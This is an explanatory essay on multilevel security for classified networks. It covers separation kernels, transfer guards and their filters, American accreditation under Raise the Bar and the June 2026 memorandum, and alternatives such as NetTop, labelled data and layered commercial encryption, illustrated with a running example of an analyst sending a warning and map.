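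The central requirement concerns flows. In the profile, a subject is a running program, as in Bell-LaPadula, and a resource is anything the kernel makes available to subjects, such as a block of memory. The configuration contains one table of permissions between partitions and another between individual subjects and resources. Under the original rule of 2004, a subject *s* could read or write a resource *r* only if both tables said so:

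allowed(*s*, *r*, mode) = subject table permits (*s*, *r*, mode) **and** partition table permits (partition of *s*, partition of *r*, mode)

*A Least Privilege Model for Static Separation Kernels* (Levin, Irvine and Nguyen, 2004) illustrates what the finer table adds with a downgrader that moves text from classified partitions to an unclassified one. A search program in partition B checks outgoing text for forbidden words and copies text without them to a buffer of clean results. The downgrader, in partition C, reads that buffer and writes to the unclassified partition D.

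The partition table has to let C read from B, but B also holds text that the search program has not yet examined. The subject table therefore lets the downgrader read only the clean results and write to only one buffer in D. The search program does not have to be trusted, because it cannot write to D, but this also means that its approval does not guarantee the text is clean. The kernel can ensure that text reaches D only through the downgrader, but not that the text is fit to release.

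The coarser partition table helps the people who approve the system. In a small example from Levin, Irvine and Nguyen, the partition table for three partitions has 9 cells, while the subject table for three subjects and ten resources has 30. A real subject table may be far longer. Levin and colleagues, who drafted the profile, argue that a security officer can understand the overall policy by reading the partition table, provided the subject table can only remove permissions.

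That condition did not last, because some vendors wanted to use one table without the other, and a draft of August 2006 allowed it. In September the agency told the drafters to let the subject table take precedence, with entries that could be allow, deny or blank. The drafters objected that a profile should state what a product must achieve, not how to build it, and they saw no reason for the finer permission to override the coarser one. The final rule, from October, is a compromise in which each table can be on or off, and the partition table applies wherever the subject table is blank.

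| Partition table | Subject table | Original rule | Final rule, only subject table on | Final rule, both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Allow | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Allow | Blank | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| Allow | Deny | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Deny or blank | Allow | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| Deny or blank | Blank | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The fourth row matters most because, with only the subject table on, the kernel permits a flow that the partition table does not. Levin and colleagues suggest that vendors could make the original rule the default, since the final rule allows everything the original allows and more.

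### Which programs need trust

Guards and encryption devices need information to travel in a loop, which makes it hard to say what the partitions separate. If partitions A and B can send to each other without restriction, they are in effect one pool of information. The profile therefore picks out a set of flows that contains no loops, which Levin and colleagues call the acyclic subset. Every permitted flow must either belong to this subset or come from a trusted subject, and the assurance behind that subject must match the value of all the information it can reach.

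Rushby's example of a system with a loop was an encryption device between a host computer and a public network. The "red" component handles unencrypted data from the host, and the "black" component deals with the network. Red sends the contents of each message to a third component, the crypto, which encrypts them and passes them to black. The network needs each message's address to route it, so red also sends the header, unencrypted, through a fourth component, the censor. The censor checks that what it receives looks like a legitimate header before passing it to black.

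A multilevel policy cannot describe this device. If a policy based on ranked levels allows information to flow from red to crypto and from crypto to black, it must also allow a direct flow from red to black, which the device exists to prevent. A separation kernel can allow the first two flows without the third because its configuration lists each flow separately.

Suppose, for simplicity, that incoming data goes straight from black to red. Four partitions have twelve possible one-way flows between them. The configuration lists five, and the kernel refuses the other seven, including red to black. Take black to red, red to crypto and red to censor as the acyclic subset:

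| Flow | Subject that writes | In the subset? | Does the subject need trust for this flow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black to red | Black | Yes | No |
| Red to crypto | Red | Yes | No |
| Red to censor | Red | Yes | No |
| Crypto to black | Crypto | No | Yes |
| Censor to black | Censor | No | Yes |

Adding either of the last two flows to the subset would complete a loop, so the crypto and the censor must be trusted. Red and black need not be, although they contain the network software, which is large and hard to check. Malicious code in red could send data to black only through the crypto or the censor.

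The result depends on which subset of the flows is kept, and the rule does not determine that, so someone who knows which side holds the secrets has to choose. Both loops in the device pass through the flow from black to red, so a designer could leave out only that flow and keep the other four. Only black would then need to be trusted, but black is one of the two components that the design was meant to leave unchecked, and this subset would rank unencrypted secrets below the public network.

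Which program performs each flow also matters. In the table, crypto writes its output into black's memory. If black instead read the output from crypto's memory, the same information would move, but black would be the subject and would need to be trusted. In the formal model that Boettcher and colleagues sketch, receivers read from the sender's memory, so a design that copied it directly would not get the benefit under the profile's test.

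The looser final rule can also undermine the analysis. If only the subject table is on, a mistaken entry that lets red write into black's buffer takes effect, although the partition table shows no such flow. Somebody would have to apply the test to the subject table to discover that red now needs trust. The profile left each system's designers and administrators to check that its configuration makes sense. Levin and colleagues describe a simpler alternative in which the partition table itself may contain no loops and only trusted subjects may exceed it. They found it "compelling", but the profile did not adopt it.

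They also corrected the published profile's description of the subset as a partial order. A partial order would have to include every indirect flow as well, which for the encryption device would mean adding a flow from black to crypto that the device does not need.

Even a correct censor leaves a small leak. Suppose a valid header may name any of 16 destinations. Malicious code in red can send 4 bits with each header through its choice of destination, and every header will look legitimate. At 10 headers a second, a 256-bit key would escape in 6.4 seconds to anyone watching the network. The censor therefore has to limit how much red can vary the headers or how often it can send them. Rushby thought a fairly simple censor could bring the rate down to an acceptable level.

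### Military uses

Separation kernels were first used in encryption devices, which the SUE was designed for. Boettcher and colleagues report that the British work influenced American encryption platforms, including the Advanced INFOSEC Machine with its Mathematically Analyzed Separation Kernel. By 2004, according to Levin and colleagues, American planners wanted a single processor board to manage encryption for several classification levels.

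Military aircraft were an obvious next step, because avionics kernels already divided one computer into partitions so that a fault in one program could not disturb another. Protection against malicious code is a stricter requirement, but it uses many of the same mechanisms. Levin and colleagues listed the F-35 and F-22 fighters, the C-17 transport, an unmanned combat aircraft and the Joint Tactical Radio System among the systems due to use separation kernels. In 2008 Boettcher and colleagues also named the F-35, along with the Navy's Zumwalt-class destroyer and the Army's Future Combat Systems. Both lists describe plans, so they show that the services wanted the technology but not how much of it they later used.

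The design also suits guards. The kernel treats the line from a guard to the low side like any other, so the guard's developers can concentrate on the program that decides what may be sent over it.

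## The case for accredited guards between networks

A separation kernel can force all outgoing text through one program, but people still have to decide what that program may release. The officials who run guards assume that information must cross between networks, because troops need warnings and allies need maps, and that a ban would only send people back to removable discs. In *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a Pentagon briefing for defence engineers, Adam (2023) listed fewer spills, infections and thefts through removable media among the benefits of a guard.

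Advocates of accredited guards want few crossings between networks, each of them narrow. A guard inspects everything that crosses, one national body tests all guards against the same requirements, and someone monitors each guard after installation. The Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (Instruction 8540.01, 2015) allows information to flow between domains only for "essential mission requirements", and only after officials have weighed the risk.

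According to Adam, a guard permits transfers between networks that are normally blocked, whereas a firewall blocks connections that are normally open. A firewall usually joins networks at the same security level and forwards packets between them. A guard forwards no packets. It examines the content itself and can change its classification.

### Access, transfer and multilevel solutions

Guards are one type of cross-domain solution. Another type, the access solution, lets a person on a higher network use a computer on a lower one without moving files between them. The user's keystrokes and mouse movements go down to the lower computer, and its screen image comes back up. That computer may be a virtual machine on the user's own workstation or a remote one in a data centre. Adam reported that more access solutions are in use than any other type.

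The analyst still cannot send her map through an access solution. She can retype the one-line warning, because the solution passes her keystrokes to the lower network. A Trojan horse on the higher network could use the same path if it could imitate her keyboard, so the product must accept input only from the physical keyboard.

A transfer solution moves the data itself, in one direction or both, and filters it on the way. The sender and receiver can be people or machines, such as a sensor sending data to a weapon. This is what most people mean by a guard.

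A multilevel solution stores data of several classifications together, usually in a database or file store, and shows users only what their clearances permit. According to Adam, it usually works with a transfer solution, which changes an item's label when someone lowers its classification.

### One message through a transfer guard

Suppose the analyst writes her warning on the Top Secret network and marks it Secret. She attaches a map as a PNG, an image format that stores every pixel exactly, and addresses the message to a headquarters on the Secret network. Guards differ in the order of their checks, and the detailed American filter standards are not public, but a guard might handle the message as follows.

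Her mail program connects to the guard, not the headquarters. Like the proxies around a diode, the guard ends that connection, keeps only the message, and opens a new connection on the Secret side if the message passes every check. This protocol break defeats attacks that use malformed packets, and it prevents a Trojan horse from hiding data in the packet headers because the guard discards them. It does not affect the message's content, and the timing of messages could still serve as a covert channel unless the guard releases them at fixed times.

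The guard then parses the message into its fields, text and attachment. It identifies the attachment by its contents, so a program renamed "map.png" fails here. Parsing is dangerous because a bug could let a file crafted by an attacker take control of the parser. The risk is higher for traffic coming up from the less trusted network. Designers can contain the damage by giving each parser its own partition that can send data only to the next check. The parser can also miss a file that is valid in two formats at once, such as a picture that the recipient's software would open as an archive.

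A schema lists the fields a message may contain and the values each may take, such as a valid time or a position inside the area of operations. The guard rejects anything that does not fit. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) likewise recommends blocking all flows by default and passing only known good data. A schema check catches unexpected fields, overlong text and embedded commands, but it cannot determine whether a well-formed value is secret.

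Well-formed values can also carry hidden data, as the headers could in Rushby's encryption device. If the latitude and longitude each have two more decimal digits than the headquarters needs, a Trojan horse can hide about 13 bits in each message unless the guard rounds the position.

Pictures have far more room for hidden data, so the guard rebuilds them. It decodes the file into a grid of pixels, discards the original, and writes a new file from the grid. Practitioners call this kind of cleaning sanitization, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *X-ARBITOR* (2021) lists it as one of the main jobs of a new guard, alongside inspection and transfer. Rebuilding removes comments, location data, code that relies on a malformed file, and anything stored after the end of the picture. If the analyst cropped the map to hide where the spy was standing, and her software saved the smaller picture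 over the larger one without shortening the file, part of the old picture could still be there. Some screenshot programs have had this fault.

Rebuilding does not remove data hidden in the pixels. If the map measures 1,000 by 800 pixels with three colour values each, a Trojan horse can set the lowest bit of every value without visible change. This hides 2.4 million bits, or 300 kilobytes, enough for a plain-text report of about 50,000 words. The guard can destroy this message by compressing the picture, but a Trojan horse can switch to coarser patterns that survive compression. At one bit per block of 8 by 8 pixels, the map still carries 12,500 bits, enough to repeat a 256-bit key 48 times. The Australian Cyber Security Centre accepts that a guard handling complex data can only reduce the bandwidth of such channels and is unlikely to eliminate the risk of theft.

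In the simpler label check, the guard refuses a message if its label is missing or above Secret, or if the recipient's network may not hold the material. A digital signature can also show that nobody has altered the text or label since the analyst approved them. The label check would catch the analyst's mistake if she attached the original report, still marked Top Secret. It would not catch a wrong label, because a label only records somebody's judgement of the content.

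The guard also searches the text for forbidden words, such as compartment names and the code names of sources. This "dirty word" search catches careless copying, but the Australian guidance warns that it will not stop deliberate theft when used alone. A thief can misspell a word, translate it, or put it in an image, where the search will miss it unless the guard also runs text recognition.

A word search also produces false alarms that a person has to review. Suppose a guard handles 10,000 messages a day, of which five contain something that should not be released. If the search flags four of those five and 2% of the harmless ones, the reviewer receives about 204 messages, 200 of them harmless. A reviewer who finds a real problem in only about one in 50 messages may well begin approving them out of habit.

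A human reviewer can notice things that a guard's filters cannot. For example, the reviewer might realise that only someone at the enemy's planning meeting could have known both the time and the place of an attack described in a message. But the reviewer must know something about the source to realise this, and will not see data hidden in an image's pixels. The Department of Defense requires "reliable human review" when a guard's limitations make it necessary. The services and agencies must then train the people who send the information and keep records that trace each release to its originator.

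Finally, the guard logs who sent the message, what it contained and which checks it passed. Logging doesn't stop a theft by itself, but if the guard keeps copies of messages, investigators who later learn how a thief hid data can search old traffic for the same method. Attackers therefore have a reason to target the logs, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre lists attacks on audit, monitoring and timekeeping systems among the threats to a guard.

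Most of the difficulty in this example comes from the map. Without it, the warning is a few fields and a sentence, which a schema can describe almost completely and a person can read in seconds. The strongest reason for keeping crossings narrow is that a guard can enforce more of its policy when it accepts fewer formats. But many users need more formats. The Australian list of typical uses begins with fixed-format messages but also includes ordinary business files, which have much more room for hidden data.

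### What Raise the Bar requires

The NSA's National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office sets American requirements for guards and runs a programme called Raise the Bar. The office formally opened in February 2019, replacing an earlier joint office. Its *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* page describes a strategy covering the design, development, assessment, installation and use of every guard that protects American classified information or is for sale abroad. The office also oversees testing and collects intelligence on threats to guards.

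The detailed requirements are kept on restricted government sites. Adam's briefing names the main document, whose version 4.1 dates from July 2022, and reports that the office updates the requirements every year. Another document sets rules for the networks on which companies develop and test guards, because an attacker could tamper with a guard before it reaches its buyer. Outsiders know the content mostly from vendors and related public standards.

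In *Learn About Commercial Cross Domain Solutions*, Owl Cyber Defense, an American maker of diodes and guards, uses the acronym RAIN for the rules that filters should be redundant, always invoked, independent and non-bypassable. "Always invoked" and "non-bypassable" also appear in NEAT, the MILS designers' list. NEAT relies on a component being simple enough to examine, while RAIN adds more filters in case one fails. Adding filters seems sensible for software that reads complicated file formats, because such software is rarely small.

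A control from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which the Aerospace Corporation reproduces, likewise calls for "redundant and independent filtering mechanisms for each data type". Independence matters because two filters that each miss one malicious picture in 100 will both miss only one in 10,000 if their failures are unrelated. If both use the same decoding library, a picture that exploits a bug in it may get past both, and the second filter adds little. Independent filters therefore need separate code, and preferably separate developers.

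Instruction 8540.01 applies similar reasoning to guards in a series. If the warning must go from Top Secret to Secret and then to an unclassified network, the instruction permits the chain only if an isolated device enforces the full policy at every step. It also recommends considering different products at the two boundaries, so that one flaw does not open both.

A separation kernel can enforce the other two rules, "always invoked" and "non-bypassable", by letting data pass only from one filter to the next. Green Hills Software, which sells such a kernel, markets it for guards that must meet Raise the Bar requirements.

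According to Owl Cyber Defense's *Cross Domain Solution FAQ*, Raise the Bar also requires all data going to or from a high-threat network, such as the internet or an unclassified government network, to pass through a hardware-enforced one-way device. A guard that handles traffic in both directions would therefore need a separate one-way path for each. Both paths still need filters, because the hardware does not inspect the data it carries.

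It is unclear whether the rule would apply to the analyst's guard. Owl Cyber Defense's *Secure Data Sharing Over High Threat Networks* defines a high-threat network more broadly, to include any network of lower classification that connects to a secure American one. The Secret network would count under that definition. Owl sells the hardware in question, so it has an interest in a broad definition.

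Public documents reveal less about monitoring. The NSA's page mentions standards for managing and monitoring guards locally and remotely, but does not describe them. Adam told engineers that they cannot install a guard and forget about it, because it needs regular patches, replacement parts and a team defending it. Remote management helps with this, but it also adds a connection through which an attacker might change the guard's rules, so that connection needs strong protection.

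### From the laboratory to a site

Guards are evaluated and then accredited, as usual, with a laboratory test of the product and a site test of each installation. DoD Instruction 8540.01 also requires several decisions around these tests. The DoD CIO still lists the instruction among current policies, although the department has since changed its name to the Department of War. The NSA's cross-domain office now does the work that the instruction assigns to its predecessor.

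The Defense Security/Cybersecurity Authorization Working Group (DSAWG) and the Information Security Risk Management Committee have most of the power. The DoD Cyber Exchange calls DSAWG "the community jury" for risks to the department's network. The committee oversees DSAWG and can make decisions itself.

| Stage | What happens | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Need | The system's owner describes the proposed flow to the office that handles cross-domain requests for its service or agency | That office, if the mission can manage without a guard |
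| Choice of product | A technical board compares the options, including having no guard | The working group, which makes the choice |
| Laboratory test of a new or changed product | A certified laboratory tests it, and the NSA conducts or supervises simulated attacks | The laboratory's assessor, if the product does not meet the requirements |
| Baseline list | The NSA's office adds the product to its list of tested guards | The NSA's office, for example if nobody has promised money for long-term support |
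| Site test | Assessors check the installed guard under a temporary authorization | The working group or the committee, by withholding that authorization |
| Authorization to operate | An official accepts the risk to the local system | That official |
| Cross-domain authorization | The working group or the committee accepts the risk to the whole department for up to three years | Either body |
| Connection | The network's provider reviews the site's security and connects it | The provider, such as the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) |
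| Operation | The local official reviews the guard every year, and inspectors visit at least every three years | The working group, by refusing an extension, or US Strategic Command, by ordering a disconnection |

The risk is accepted twice because a mistake could harm people beyond the local site. The official at an air base can accept a risk to the base's own systems. But if the base's guard lets an attacker into the Secret network, everybody else on that network is exposed, so a body that represents them also decides whether to accept the risk. This is a good reason for central approval even if the local official is competent and careful.

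Intelligence networks have their own rules. If the analyst's Top Secret system belongs to JWICS, the intelligence community's network, the Defense Intelligence Agency authorizes shared guards there under the Director of National Intelligence's policy. The military services can also add conditions. The U.S. Army (2024) told its organisations to request only guards on the baseline list and to get approval from both the working group and the committee before using one.

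The process strongly favours existing products. Adam estimated that building a new guard takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars, and a full laboratory assessment covers every feature, including those the customer will not use. Later changes need only a smaller test of what has changed. Another organisation that buys the same product can reuse the earlier results and test only what depends on its own site. ExecutiveBiz reported that Everfox's MESA, a product based on an access solution, recently joined the list after its laboratory assessment.

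The instruction also requires an organisation to use an existing department-wide service if one meets its needs. A new customer needs no further approval if the guard's configuration and authorization stay the same. DISA now offers a shared service for transferring software across domains. The U.S. Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution as a Service Policy* (2025), which covers guards in the Army's cloud, called the existing infrastructure "bifurcated and not standardized" and warned that this increased risk. A few well-run guards should be easier to patch and monitor than hundreds of local ones. However, a flaw in a shared guard affects all of its customers, which makes the guard a more attractive target.

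An organisation that needs a guard not on the list can request an exception if it justifies the request and explains how it will move to a listed product. In an emergency, the working group's chair can grant temporary approval within 24 to 48 hours. Data transfers on removable media need approval only from the organisation's own authorizing official, so copying to a disc requires fewer approvals than installing a guard, even though officials promote guards as the safer choice.

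The authorities' case is weaker because outsiders cannot check its most important evidence. Anyone can read the old protection profile for separation kernels or the certificate for a commercial diode, but the requirements for guards are restricted. Outsiders can learn from the baseline list that a guard passed, but not exactly which requirements it met. This secrecy may make attacks harder, but it also makes the public case depend heavily on trust in the NSA's testing.

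### Australian guidance

Australia's public guidance relies more on each organisation's judgement. It gives principles for choosing filters and for designing and operating the system securely, and it strongly recommends a technical assessment, but it has no equivalent of the American stages at which a guard can be refused. It also warns that accepting the risk of one guard does not justify accepting the risk of another, even if they use the same components. The American rules are similar in part, allowing test results to be reused but still requiring a test at each site.

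The Australian Cyber Security Centre also describes how an attack can use both directions: an attacker on the low side sends up malicious software, which looks for secrets and sends them back down through the return path. A guard that only inspects outgoing traffic for secrets does not stop the malicious software from entering. The guidance asks organisations to identify in advance any single component whose failure could expose the high side, and to design the guard to fail safely.

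### The June 2026 memorandum

The legal basis of the American system changed on June 12, 2026, when President Trump signed the memorandum NSPM-12. The White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026) rescinded NSD-42, the 1990 directive that gave the NSA its authority over the security of national security systems, and NSM-8, the 2022 directive that gave the NSA's cross-domain office its national role.

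The NSA director keeps most of that role. The director is still the main adviser on guards, and must develop better standards and technologies for them and test products before approval. But the director now sets requirements "through" the Committee on National Security Systems, whose chair is a member of the National Security Council staff. The director is one of the committee's four members, along with officials representing the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the White House budget office. The NSA supplies its permanent staff, so the agency will probably still write most of the technical detail.

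The memorandum also extends these requirements to "alternative technical solutions for the separation of security domains". An earlier passage refers to separating classification levels "whether between systems or on the same system". The memorandum does not define the alternatives, but a computer divided by a separation kernel would seem to qualify, and so might a shared system that controls access by labels on the data. Supporters of those approaches could gain a formal approval process in which a guard between networks is not the normal solution. How much this helps them depends on the requirements that the committee writes.

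Raise the Bar's status is less settled than before. Green Hills reported that NSM-8 required agencies to report their progress towards it and any funding shortfalls that kept them from complying. That requirement ended with NSM-8, though the committee could restore it. The new memorandum does not mention Raise the Bar and gives the committee 90 days to decide which existing NSA directives to keep.

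The committee was due to issue a roadmap by August 11 and to finish that review by September 10. It also has until December 9 to finish revising or withdrawing its older policies. As of early October, it does not appear to have published a roadmap or new cross-domain requirements. They may exist, because the memorandum tells the committee to publish its guidance on a portal for the people who own and run national security systems, which outsiders may not be able to read.

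## The case for fewer boundaries and labelled data

Supporters of guards want safer transfers between networks, but critics want fewer separate networks, because the boundaries can block access that the secrecy rules permit. Under Bell-LaPadula, an analyst with a Top Secret clearance may read any Secret file that her job requires. But if that file is on a separate Secret network, a search from her Top Secret workstation won't find it unless somebody has copied it to the Top Secret network.

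### What separate networks cost

The most visible drawback of separating networks is duplicate equipment. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US Central Command needed access to many coalition networks at its Florida headquarters, and the machines for them strained the available space and power. This account comes from *NetTop Eight Years Later* by Meushaw and Simard, who built a product meant to help with the problem.

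Coalitions make the problem worse because each partner is allowed to see different things. With five partner nations, the Americans might share a document with any of 31 groups of one or more partners (2⁵ − 1). Commanders make do with a few networks, since nobody builds 31, so some partners miss documents they could have had.

Separate networks can also hide connections between facts. Suppose a report on the Secret network mentions fuel trucks moving forward, and an intercept on the Top Secret network mentions cancelled leave. An analyst connects them only if she searches both networks, and pattern-finding software cannot connect them until someone copies the Secret data to the Top Secret network. Daughety and colleagues add that sending very large datasets through a guard makes processing too slow to be useful. They also say that adapting existing guards to new uses costs too much, though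 they were proposing a rival design.

Delay pushes people towards workarounds. Meushaw and Simard describe managers at the NSA who needed a program of doubtful origin, found the normal review too slow, and considered installing it anyway. Elsewhere, analysts had to carry suspicious files to a standalone computer and clean it after each infection, which made their jobs "unworkable". These anecdotes come from people with a solution to offer, and they don't show how often such problems occurred.

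The critics also argue that a very secure product protects nothing if people refuse to use it. The NSA had encouraged companies to build high-assurance systems since the early 1980s, but government users bought ordinary Windows computers, which were cheaper and did more. If users would otherwise choose those, a moderately secure shared computer may be an improvement. This seems to me the critics' best argument, but it is weaker where officials can forbid the insecure option, as they can on a classified network.

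### NetTop: one level per virtual machine

In 1999 the NSA's advisory board asked the agency's researchers to find, within a year, a way to protect secrets on the commercial computers people used. The result was NetTop, which combined VMware with Security-Enhanced Linux. VMware is commercial software that runs several operating systems as "guests" on one PC. Security-Enhanced Linux is an NSA version of Linux that applies strict rules to every program.

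Linux was the host, which ran the guests and kept them apart. It had no user accounts and ran no application except VMware, and no network connection could reach it. Each guest ran Windows or another ordinary operating system at a single classification level, and the user saw the guests as separate windows on one screen. An encryption program could run in its own guest between Windows and the network, so malicious code in Windows could attack it only through a network interface.

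The design resembles a MILS workstation, but the layer that separates the levels is far larger than a separation kernel. Meushaw and Simard accepted this because, by their account, MILS products could not run Windows, although those products gave much stronger isolation.

The NSA tested the idea twice before anyone used it for real work. In the first test, seven analysts spent ten weeks writing hostile programs inside one guest. They could crash that guest, but the host and the other guests kept running. In the second, fifteen trainee network specialists spent twelve weeks in 2001 attacking a machine whose two guests were on different networks. The host was so restricted that they had to ask for looser rules to get a foothold, though some had expected to find "holes big enough to drive a truck through". The trainees found things to improve but no fatal flaw.

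Those results are decent evidence that NetTop resists easy attacks. They are much weaker evidence that it would resist a foreign intelligence service that can spend years on the problem, or that later versions of VMware, with different code, are as secure. The trainees thought NetTop good enough to separate Top Secret from Secret, but would not give an unqualified recommendation for adding an Unclassified network.

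Central Command's version could reach six networks at once. After more than three years, the NSA approved NetTop for classified work, but only to separate Top Secret from Secret. The builders had also assumed that every user would be cleared for the highest network connected. That clearance limits the harm a user can do, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who comes in over the Secret network.

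By 2008 intelligence agencies had several thousand NetTops in daily use. Meushaw and Simard were still disappointed, because they had hoped a large commercial market would bring the price down, and none appeared. They also admitted mistakes at Central Command, where they had not arranged round-the-clock support. When one Windows guest crashed there, an experienced operator pressed the reset button out of habit and restarted every guest on the machine.

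NetTop let the analyst work at both levels from one desk, but its approved plan prohibited moving data between them, so she would still have had to retype the spy's warning.

### How a labelled-data request works

With labelled data, access is decided separately for each item. Each document carries its classification and handling rules, and software checks them against the reader at each access request. A Department of the Air Force instruction already requires tags for classification, markings, disclosure and handling "to support access control". The same idea appears in the department's plan for zero trust, an approach in which being inside a network does not by itself give anyone access. *DAF Zero Trust* states the goal for data as "Data As The New Perimeter".

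Tags alone do not stop anyone who can copy the file, so stronger versions also encrypt each item. Designs differ, but a request might go like this:

1. When the analyst saves her warning, her software attaches a label, encrypts the text with a new key, and signs the label and text together so that nobody can swap the label unnoticed. It then locks the item's key so that only a key server can unlock it.
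2. A soldier finds the item in a catalogue and asks to open it. His computer sends the label and the locked key to the server.
3. An identity system confirms who he is and supplies his clearance, compartments, nationality and current assignment. Another check establishes which levels his computer may handle.
4. A policy program compares these facts with the label. Every condition must hold.
5. If they all do, the server unlocks the key and sends it to his computer in a form that only that computer can use. It records the decision either way.
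6. His computer decrypts the text and displays it.

Suppose the analyst has three items. The spy's report is Top Secret, in a compartment, and for Americans only. The warning is Secret and releasable to one ally. The map is Secret and for Americans only.

| Reader and device | Spy's report | Warning | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst, Top Secret workstation | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| American soldier, Secret laptop | Refused | Opens | Opens |
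| Allied officer, Secret laptop | Refused | Opens | Refused |
| American soldier, unclassified phone | Refused | Refused | Refused |

This approach appeals to coalitions because the allied officer does not need his own network. However, somebody still has to write the warning and decide that it is only Secret. Labelled data makes that decision easier to carry out, but it does not help the person classify the warning correctly.

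### What has to be trusted instead

A wrong label matters more when labels control access. On a Secret network, a file mistakenly marked Unclassified stays among people with Secret clearances until it crosses a guard. Under label-based access, the mistake alone opens the file to everyone with a lower clearance. If one label in 10,000 were too low, a store of 10 million documents would contain 1,000 such mistakes.

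The identity system becomes as sensitive as the documents. An attacker who can edit its records could add a compartment to an ordinary account, and every later check would then work as designed but approve someone who should not have access. The key server is a similar target. Separate key servers for each level would limit the damage but bring back some of the duplication that the critics object to.

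The reader's computer is the hardest part, because encryption stops protecting a document once somebody opens it. If a Trojan horse is running in the analyst's word processor while she has the spy's report open, it can copy the text into a new document labelled Secret, which the key server will then release to anyone cleared for Secret. ADEPT-50 had the same weakness. To prevent this, her computer must either give each level its own partition or label every new document at the highest level she has read. Partitions need a trustworthy host, and raising the labels recreates the overclassification that the critics wanted to escape.

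AI systems that retrieve documents raise the same problems. A program searches a document store and passes the best matches to a language model, which writes an answer. In *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield*, Collins (2026) reports that Ron Wilcom, of the contractor Clarity Business Solutions, recommends a single index that filters by the attributes of both reader and document, because separate stores lose context. The filter has to run before the model receives the text. Even then, an answer built from several Secret documents may need a higher label than any of them, as with Landwehr's picture and caption.

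### Two layers of commercial encryption

A third proposal is to cut the cost of cables and circuits. The NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified programme lets agencies send classified data across untrusted networks if two independent layers of commercial encryption protect it.

Suppose a Secret network spans two bases. At the first base, one device encrypts the traffic and a second device encrypts it again. The traffic then crosses the public internet, and two devices at the other base remove the layers in reverse order. An attacker who breaks the outer layer finds only more encrypted data.

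The two layers help only if one flaw cannot defeat both. The NSA used to require that they come from different manufacturers. According to the NSA's *CSfC Components List*, one manufacturer may now supply both if it shows that the two products have significantly different code and independent cryptography, and that the arrangement adds no supply-chain risk. Samsung has this approval for the two layers that encrypt files stored on some of its phones.

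This programme gives limited support to the case for fewer boundaries because its tunnels connect only networks at the same security level. One installation can carry several levels over the same equipment, but it must keep them separate. A base therefore saves on wiring and government-built encryption devices, but its Secret and Top Secret networks stay apart, and the analyst gains no new way to send her warning to a lower-level network.

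Coalition use is also limited, because the United States must own or operate every component when foreign partners are involved. Responsibility is split between a senior NSA official, who accepts the risk in the published design, and the local authorizing official, who answers for whether the installation follows it. On a phone, both tunnels end on the device, so an attacker who controls the phone while it is in use can read the data however many layers protected it in transit.

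### Moves in 2025 and 2026

American officials have moved towards labelling data but have not promised to remove the networks. DISA's data strategy for fiscal years 2025 to 2027 includes tagging, standards for classifying data, and enforcement through its zero-trust system. The June 2026 memorandum on national security systems also allows for alternatives to guards.

The Department of the Air Force (2026) has the clearest ambition. Its AI strategy promises a data and technology layer "accessible across all security levels and forward-deployed locations", but does not explain how that layer would keep the levels apart. A spokesperson said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Air Force Pushes ‘AI-First’ Strategy* that the "multi-level security foundation" lets the service build AI models on lower networks and move them to higher ones. A diode can already carry that upward traffic. The spokesperson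 also listed "robust cross-domain solutions" as part of the architecture, so the Air Force plans to keep its guards.

Trade reports go further than the strategy and the spokesperson's quoted remarks, neither of which describes an automated downgrader. GovCIO Media & Research wrote that the approach would let insights from the highest levels reach troops in real time, so a person or program would have to decide equally quickly what is releasable. Collins wrote that the Air Force was prioritizing "automated multi-level security", in an article that also advertised a conference panel on the subject.

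The labels this approach depends on do not seem ready. John Ohlund, who leads a team on the Air Force's battle management system, told ExecutiveGov that the service wanted to improve its data tagging and that the work would bring business to companies.

The Air Force wants its AI tools to work when units lose their connections, but a unit that cannot reach the key server cannot request a key. Commanders could load keys onto devices in advance, but an enemy who captured a device might also get its keys. Commanders also could not withdraw access until the device reconnected.

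### One flaw and every level

Defenders of strict separation object that a shared host lets one mistake expose every classification level it carries. If a computer runs an Unclassified guest and a Top Secret guest, an attacker can take control of the Unclassified guest by emailing it a malicious document. The attacker can then take over the host by exploiting a bug in the software that imitates a disk or network card for that guest. The host can read the Top Secret guest's memory, and encryption inside that guest does not prevent this. Daughety and colleagues list this kind of escape among the threats that their own shared design must withstand.

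If a user has separate workstations for Unclassified and classified work, a malicious email gives the attacker only the Unclassified one. To reach the other, he needs a second way in, such as a disc that somebody carries across. If an agency instead runs both on one machine and puts the same host software on thousands of desks, an attacker who finds a bug that lets him cross between them can try it on every desk.

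The trainees' reluctance about Unclassified networks in 2001 fits this objection, since an internet connection is the easiest place to start such an attack. NetTop's restriction to neighbouring levels reduces the danger, but the analyst then needs a second computer for the internet. The objection also applies to labelled data, where the identity system and key server take the place of the host. It is weaker against layered encryption, which keeps the networks separate.

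In response, Meushaw and Simard proposed to improve the host over time. They pointed out that NetTop had resisted both the tests and known attacks on VMware, and they hoped to move it onto a high-assurance operating system. They discussed this with several vendors but could not overcome the vendors' worries about the effect on their own products.

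## Whether proofs and evaluations show that software separation holds

Supporters of separation kernels respond to the fear that one flaw could expose every level by pointing out that their kernels are small enough to prove correct. They have reason to want more than testing. Rushby's *Verification of Secure Systems* (1981) recounts the Anderson Panel's 1972 finding that no known team of hired attackers had yet failed to break into its target. The owners of one large system spent 10 to 15 person-years and made more than 250 changes fixing the flaws the attackers found, but the attackers broke into the repaired version in less than a person-week. Rushby added that even if the system had held out, its owners would have learned only that it resisted those particular attacks.

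### One register left uncleared

It is hard to say what a proof of separation should prove. Rushby worked this out on a toy kernel. In a simpler version of that kernel, two partitions, Red and Black, take turns on a processor with a single 16-bit register, R. When Red's turn ends, the kernel copies R into Red's save area and loads R from Black's.

If the programmer forgets both copying steps, whatever Red leaves in R is still there when Black starts. If each partition runs for 10 milliseconds in every 20, Red hands over to Black 50 times a second. It can pass 16 bits each time, or 800 bits a second, so a 256-bit key takes about a third of a second.

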